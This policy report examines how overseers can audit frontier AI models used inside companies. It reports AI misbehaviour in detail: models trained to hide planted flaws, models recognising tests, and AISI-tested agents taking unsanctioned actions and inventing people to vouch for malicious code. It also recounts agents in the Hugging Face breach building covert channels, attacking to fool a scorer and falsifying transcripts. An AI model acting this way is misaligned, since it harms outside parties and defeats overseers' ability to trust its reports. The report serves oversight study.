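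The agents' successes depended on interpretability and the training-data search, which supports the explanation for the human teams' results. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may overstate the agent's ability.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

The later and much larger *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using both a weaker and a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

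An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
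| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools each used a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. It never tried raw text in two-thirds of the runs where that option was available.

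Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped less than advocates of deep access might expect. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, five such tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger method, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. The investigator often could not separate useful signals from noise or turn a clue into the right hypothesis.

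This does not overturn the 2025 result, because the AuditBench investigator could not search the training data. To use the tools that worked best, an overseer would also need the developer to let them remove the chat format or write part of the model's reply. They could do neither through an ordinary chat window or by watching a demonstration.

The way researchers trained a model affected the investigator's success about as much as the choice of tools did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat. An overseer will not know in advance which group a company's model resembles.

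In one planted behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this through chat. When it made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. This clue helped the investigator find the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A model could similarly treat government inspectors differently from other users, and the inspectors would see only how it treated them.

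Other experiments have given more encouraging results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 frontier models in automated conversations, using 111 starting instructions, and elicited deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Such tests can find real problems, but nobody knows how many they missed, because there is no complete list of a real model's flaws to check the results against.

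Researchers have also studied whether auditors can detect a model that deliberately underperforms. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough in one auditing game on this question. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that a game with ten models and one audit team cannot establish a detection rate.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) defines the terms most of this research uses. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the model and read its output. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results. Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits require more than black-box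 access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the system they are auditing. Documents can describe a model that differs from the one in use, so an overseer who receives only a written risk summary, as California's does, lacks even this minimum.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combine these distinctions into three levels:

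| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with limited views of internal activity and some retraining | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or decisions that depend on the results |

An internal model that could take over much of a company's research would probably require AL3. This level also carries the greatest security risk, because an auditor with a detailed view of a model's internals may be able to reconstruct parts of it. The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting auditors work through a controlled interface or on site.

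Auditors may benefit from asking for the ability to retrain a model even when the developer refuses to show them the model's internals. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a technique for training a model to report its own hidden objectives. Auditors can use this technique without seeing the model's internal activity or original training data.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can defeat an honest audit. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Evidence of this goes back some years. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus remarked unprompted that it seemed to be taking a test, and that researchers later found Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of an alignment test. In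 September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that an experimental OpenAI model mentioned being tested more often as its training progressed.

A model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when the model recognises that it is being tested, although recognising a test does not prove that it will change its behaviour. A demonstration for legislators is especially easy to recognise, since it usually has a tidy task, a short history and no real consequences. If the model refuses to help with sabotage in a demonstration, legislators may learn little about how it behaves when it works unsupervised with access to the training code, even if the company's staff sincerely believe in what they are showing.

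Demonstrations are better evidence of what a model can do. If a model breaks into a test network in front of a committee, it has that ability whether or not it detected that people were watching. A failure to break in would be harder to interpret.

Overseers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Li and colleagues' benchmark also measures how easily models recognise a particular test, so an overseer could check a planned test before relying on it. Internal models also leave records of real work, and an overseer could read a sample of them without staging a test, although a model might still behave better if it suspected that the company monitored its work.

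### What a developer controls and how overseers can respond

A developer decides which version of a model the overseer examines, so it could test many versions and present the best behaved. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of selection in simpler prediction models, such as those that assess loan applicants. They found that auditors who checked the training data and code could miss the selection, because retraining reproduced the chosen model. Auditors could catch it if the company had to register in advance how it would choose a model.

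The developer could also substitute a different version of the model during the audit. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish several models from compressed copies based on the text each produced. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although similar ones had distinguished entirely different models about 98% of the time. A dishonest developer could also detect known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

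The best countermeasure is a register that lists every version in internal use, with a digital fingerprint of its weights. The overseer would choose what to test from the register, and secure hardware could then confirm which version was answering. The register should also record changes to settings, because *CertClaim* (2026) points out that an honest company that changes them can appear to have swapped the model.

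A company might also let the model search the code base and run experiments for hours when staff use it, but give overseers only a chat window. Overseers should test the model with the tools and permissions that staff use, then add their own. They also need a version without the usual refusals and filters, so that they don't mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability.

Companies often give outside evaluators too little time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators had about a week with two recent Claude models. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, since they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The law could set a minimum review period that starts when internal use begins. The model may change substantially during the review, so overseers would also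 need access to later versions.

If the company selects which logs the overseer sees, it can leave out the worst ones, so the overseer should draw a random sample from the original records instead. If one in every 1,000 work sessions contains serious misbehaviour, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 63% chance of including at least one such session, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The overseer must still recognise the misbehaviour, and the records must be complete.

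Overseers can test whether they are getting complete information by asking about things they already know. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) applies this idea to audits that check for unequal treatment of two groups. In a balanced audit of 400 cases, a company may need to change only two answers to hide an excess gap of one percentage point. To catch such changes, the auditor can include some cases whose true answers it already knows. If it knew 20 of the 400 answers and the company changed two at random, the chance of catching a change would be about 10%. If the company changed 20, the chance would be about 65%. An overseer who had learned of several incidents from employees could likewise ask for all incident records and check whether they included those incidents.

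Staff can explain what the records omit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists interviews, incident records, company policies and code among the information auditors may need. The overseer should choose whom to interview, including junior engineers, and speak to them without managers or company lawyers present. Employees also need a direct route to the overseer, legal protection against dismissal and an exemption from confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues' paper on internal deployment cites research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. An announced visit may therefore show unusually careful work, so some checks should be unannounced.

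A company can redact real secrets without ruining an audit, depending on what it removes. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits for racial disparities in two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other health-insurance coverage. Adding random noise to summary figures did little harm when the sample was larger than 5,000 people. Removing minor details about individuals also did little harm, but removing a single important one could mislead the auditor. Cutting the sample size by 70% reduced the proportion of reliable estimates from 100% to 68%.

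A company cannot fairly judge which details are important to an investigation of itself. Cleared overseers should therefore read the original documents, on the company's premises if necessary, and make redactions only in the material they pass on to others. If the law lets a company withhold something, the company should have to list the omission and give a reason that an independent person can review.

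Penalties for false statements would support all of these measures, but they can also encourage vagueness. Chou and colleagues assume that companies will avoid outright lies that could bring severe penalties and instead describe manipulation in broad terms such as "model search". The penalties should therefore also cover misleading omissions, and overseers should ask for numbers. A named executive should sign the answers so that someone has a personal reason to check them.

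### What laboratory audits cannot show

In these auditing games the model was hiding something, but the people running the experiment had no reason to obstruct the auditors. Marks and colleagues gave three teams the real weights and training data. A company with reasons to conceal a problem could have removed the revealing documents first, and those teams might then have done no better than the fourth. The courts that the NSA misinformed were getting bad information from the institution itself, so better tools for questioning a model would not have helped them.

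Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw, and the investigator could make ten guesses, so the results cannot show how often auditors would raise false alarms. A real overseer may be examining a sound model and would quickly lose credibility after nine wrong accusations. Treutlein and colleagues did include harmless models, but only two.

These success rates could be higher or lower than auditors would achieve on a frontier model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than problems that emerge during ordinary training. But their investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and experts with better AI assistance might find more. Anthropic staff produced much of this evidence, and the company has an interest in how outsiders audit it. The AuditBench researchers have released their models and methods, so others can check the results.

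None of these experiments tested whether auditors could discover a model they hadn't been told about, or learn that managers had ignored a warning. A more useful experiment would let a team inside a developer hide a planted problem by choosing which model version the auditors see, editing the logs and coaching the staff. Several groups of auditors would look for the problem. One group would get only the company's presentation, and the others would have different rights to raw records and private interviews. Comparing their results would show how much each right helped auditors find the problem.

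## What AI institutes and invited investigators have found in unreleased models

Government AI institutes are the closest existing equivalent to security-cleared overseers of AI. Their staff test models before public release, often with the safeguards removed. They have measured new models' capabilities well, but there is little public evidence that developers changed much as a result. The worst publicly known failure of an internal model was the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face itself raised the alarm, and outside investigators arrived about two weeks later.

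### What the access agreements cover

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their most advanced models before release. In August 2024, CAISI, under an earlier name, announced its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

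NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements CAISI added with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. They allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing may happen in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

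NIST did not say whether "unreleased" means a model due out the following month or one that its developer will never sell. It also did not say whether developers must share every model, how soon they must do so, or who decides what to publish.

AISI's access also depends on voluntary agreements, Shepparton News reports. US officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The institutes therefore rely on developers to give them access and to act on what they find.

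NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes one. CAISI found flaws that could let an attacker take over a session of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Defenders of confidential scrutiny predict this kind of quick, undramatic repair. But the product was already on sale, so the example isn't evidence about models that stay inside a company.

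### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's main test of Claude Mythos Preview used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

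AISI noted that the simulated network had no staff defending it and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested in May, took over the network in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. A developer can thus make a model more capable without announcing a new one, and its staff may be using the improved version while overseers rely on results from the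 old one.

AISI's tests also let outsiders compare rival companies' models on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

AISI reported no change by Anthropic in response to either test. Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, and AISI directed its advice to potential targets of such a model, urging them to install security updates and control access to their systems. The tests helped people outside Anthropic prepare, but did not examine what the model had been doing inside the company, where staff had used an early version since February.

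### An institute's test that reached real people

In July 2026, AI agents (models working by themselves with software tools) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during an AISI test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and the actions occurred in ten of those runs. To measure the models' full ability, it had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

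In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it said that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds (21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so that the agent believed no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

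OpenAI pointed out in response that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it is less reassuring about the models, because an employee would not need to be told not to deceive strangers.

AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. A week earlier, OpenAI had publicly disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a hacking test. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. An overseer that runs dangerous models also needs supervision, and AISI said it planned to have METR review the incident.

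AISI promised to tighten its own network controls, monitor tests live and check that each task has a permitted solution. It said it was still investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it did not report that either company had changed its models.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

On September 28 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. A pre-release version of Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's filters, but this time every target was simulated.

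By contrast, OpenAI's system card for Astra, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, had called the model "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

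OpenAI and AISI may both be right, because a model can respect limits in one kind of task and ignore them in another. But anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have thought the problem was shrinking. Socket, a company that sells protection against supply-chain attacks, complained that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the unfavourable outside findings, although the system card included them. Independent testing was most valuable here because it produced a result the developer had little reason to advertise.

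OpenAI's only visible response was to disclose AISI's result in the system card. It still released the model, with customer filters that AISI had switched off for its test. OpenAI has acknowledged that its research work often runs without those protections, so the result may matter more for internal use than for customers.

### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

The July breach began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release it.

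Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they began leaving one another messages on a server that supplied them with software. OpenAI's account of what followed includes several missed warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
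| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board; the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After the server fails, staff discover that someone has taken administrator control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests on a rebuilt server |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
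| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and it works out that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that Hugging Face had concluded that an autonomous AI system was attacking it, but the public did not learn whose system it was until OpenAI's announcement.

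OpenAI's staff saw the message board twice before the breach, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. Hugging Face's disclosure did not lead OpenAI directly to its own agents, but the two companies were able to establish the connection by comparing the stolen credentials within a day of OpenAI's last alert.

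### What the invited investigators could check

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but believed it would help the group.

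METR had recently described what a thorough independent investigation would need, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. At OpenAI it got part of this:

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
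| Complete records, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus the message board; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data for similar behaviour | None; the behaviour's origins in training were out of scope |

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them, and estimated from this that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not hide a large part of the attack from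 them, at least within the dates it had set.

Those dates ran from June 26 to July 13. The investigators did not examine the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned remedies. They could not establish whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They did not check OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before it came out.

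The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught one. The agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and at least 96 transcripts contained faked results. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

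OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and allowed it to include at most 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One of the removals they noted was about how the company had trained and used the internal model, which any overseer of internal models would want to know.

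METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. It admitted that its judgement calls in drafting were affected by concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. METR stands by its conclusions and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong was less impressed and wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. With legal powers of that kind, investigators would not depend on companies inviting them back.

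### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and METR published explanations of the attack on the same day, and the two conflict in places. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Guarding the answers more closely would help prevent such attacks if OpenAI is right, but on METR's account the agents would still have had a reason to break in.

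OpenAI and METR also differ over the falsified records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. They may be referring to different logs, but a reader cannot tell. Without METR's findings, the public would have had only OpenAI's simpler and more reassuring account.

### What OpenAI changed, and why

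OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and stopped training and running the internal model on July 25. Staff had reported by July 23 that all work with that family of models had ended, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29. Since OpenAI missed a version of its own model during an emergency, an outside overseer would need a reliable register of versions even more.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its training and testing. After a serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but METR's terms did not allow it to test the claim.

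Most of the emergency measures came before the outside investigators arrived, so the investigators did not prompt them. OpenAI says the investigators' work informed its own analysis. The investigators also gave the public a much fuller account of the agents' motives, but it is harder to show that they caused any particular fix.

### Testing before release and watching internal use

Testing before release measures what a model can do, usually over a few days or weeks. It cannot replace oversight of internal use, which tracks what the model is actually doing, what access staff have given it and how they respond when something goes wrong. The Hugging Face breach shows why, because the model that drove it had no release date to trigger a review.

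Even if AISI had tested that model in June, it might have learned only that the model was very good at hacking, which OpenAI was already trying to measure. The failures were the shared server, the impossible tasks and the June 27 decision to let the test continue. To catch them, an overseer would have needed OpenAI's incident records and enough technical knowledge to see why messages between supposedly isolated agents were alarming. OpenAI's responders had the records and still misjudged them, so access alone might not have prevented the breach. But an outsider with no stake in finishing the tests would have had less reason to let them continue.

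The published terms of CAISI's agreements do not provide this kind of continuing access. They allow testing after release, when the public already has the model. The METR and Redwood investigation examined internal use, but only after the harm had occurred and only for a period that OpenAI chose. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could come closer to providing continuing access if their terms cover incident records as well as models.

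### What the unpublished findings might contain

NIST's announcement gives the number of CAISI's evaluations but not how many found a serious problem, led to a fix or covered models that will never go on sale. The classified review of frontier models that began in 2026 will produce more results that the public cannot see.

The published cases are not a fair sample of the rest, because both July incidents affected outsiders. One affected Hugging Face, and the other affected users of GitHub, a public code-sharing site. An institute has a reason to keep embarrassing findings quiet if it depends on invitations, and a reason to publicise dramatic ones if it needs funding. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the recent incidents were stunts to show off the developers' new tools. Because these incentives conflict, outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results are better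 or worse than the published ones.

The most useful figure an institute could publish without revealing a secret would be how many of the serious problems it reported were gone when it tested again. This would show how often developers fixed the problems they were told about.

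## The confidential American review of frontier models in 2026

Since August 2026, American developers have been able to submit their most capable models to a federal review more secretive than CAISI's testing. The standard for choosing models is classified, and the White House has refused to publish the rules. The review is a few months old, so most of the evidence is about how officials set it up and whom they told.

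### What the order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a review that works as follows:

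1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA makes this "determination" after consulting White House advisers and the head of CISA.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies.
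4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The order also rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing of new models, including their development.

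The second step is ambiguous. As the order is worded, the director decides where the threshold lies, but Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director also decides whether each model crosses that threshold. The difference matters because an official who rules on individual models has more opportunity to favour one company over another.

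On either reading, the benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could do most of a company's AI research but was no better at hacking than its predecessors might fall below the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. The order provides no new money. It also concentrates sensitive details about models in federal computer systems, which could attract the spies and criminals the order is meant to guard against.

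Participation is voluntary, but developers have reason to feel some pressure. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### A rulebook that only some companies have seen

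Officials met the August 1 deadline. On August 4 they presented the framework at the White House to invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to release the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The European Union and Britain could not or would not say whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners.

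The companies had sent back edits to a draft. But officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. Legislators in restricted briefings face a similar problem. A company's lawyers would struggle to advise on rules that a colleague had seen only once, at a meeting.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

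Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that officials asked companies to submit models that were as close to launch as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration would run the review together. That could bring in more expertise, but would also make it harder to tell who was responsible if the review missed a problem.

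According to Axios, the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The Hugging Face breach was such an incident, but it happened before officials had finished the framework, so it is not evidence that the review failed. OpenAI disclosed its role only ten days before the date on the document, which left little time to add a reporting process. Officials could have added one later, but the framework still lacked one in September.

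### The arguments over secrecy

The White House gave Semafor no reason for keeping the framework private. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) cites sources who said that defenders of the secrecy pointed to national security and the likelihood that the framework would change with the technology. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House has also argued that some tests may contain classified information. One official said that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

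There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that publishing the benchmark could reveal to adversaries which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model to score just below the threshold. The list of trusted partners is sensitive too, because criminals would learn from it which organisations held a powerful hacking tool.

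These reasons apply much less to the procedure. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works." He is probably right, since a foreign hacker gains little from knowing which office receives a model or how a company can dispute a decision. The government could publish new versions as the framework changed. If the document mixes procedure with sensitive technical details, officials could remove those details and release the rest.

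Keeping the procedure secret may also weaken the review. People familiar with the August meeting told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies.

Critics on the right and left have objected for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Trahan, the Democratic co-sponsor of the *FRONTIER Act*, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people can see and question its work. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. These omissions make it harder for anyone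 outside the executive branch to tell whether the review works, even if the officials running it are competent.

### The public-records suit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal offices for the framework on August 7. It sued them on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal basis for the review, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

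The group argued that secret rules block the usual ways of holding officials to account. Legislators cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms they have not seen, courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and a company cannot know why officials rejected it. These are the parties who would raise what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm.

Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides struck an agreement that month. But on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It described them in an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small news site, summarises:

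| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberations |
| Draft executive order, dated May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberations |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential business information |

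The government's first ground for withholding the framework was the national security exemption, which protects classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been imprecise, or the government may have classified some or all of the document afterwards. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by November 6.

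According to the index, officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, about five weeks before the date on the framework, and drew them from confidential customer lists they had received for national security purposes. If the developers supplied those lists, early access may go mainly to organisations that already buy from the big AI companies. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software could need the model just as much but have no way onto the list.

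The government pointed only to the draft executive order and its discussion with Justice Department lawyers as the legal basis for the review. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Wyden had made a similar complaint about the NSA's phone records. But the NSA collected those records without the callers' consent, whereas officials may need little special authority to test a model that a company has offered them. They would need much more to stop the company from releasing it.

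### What Congress has asked and been shown

On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials with nine questions about how the administration restricts access to AI models. In the letter, posted by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), they asked which standards the administration used, who made the decisions, how a company could present evidence or appeal, and whether independent experts could help with the benchmark. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and urged the administration to work with Congress on a law.

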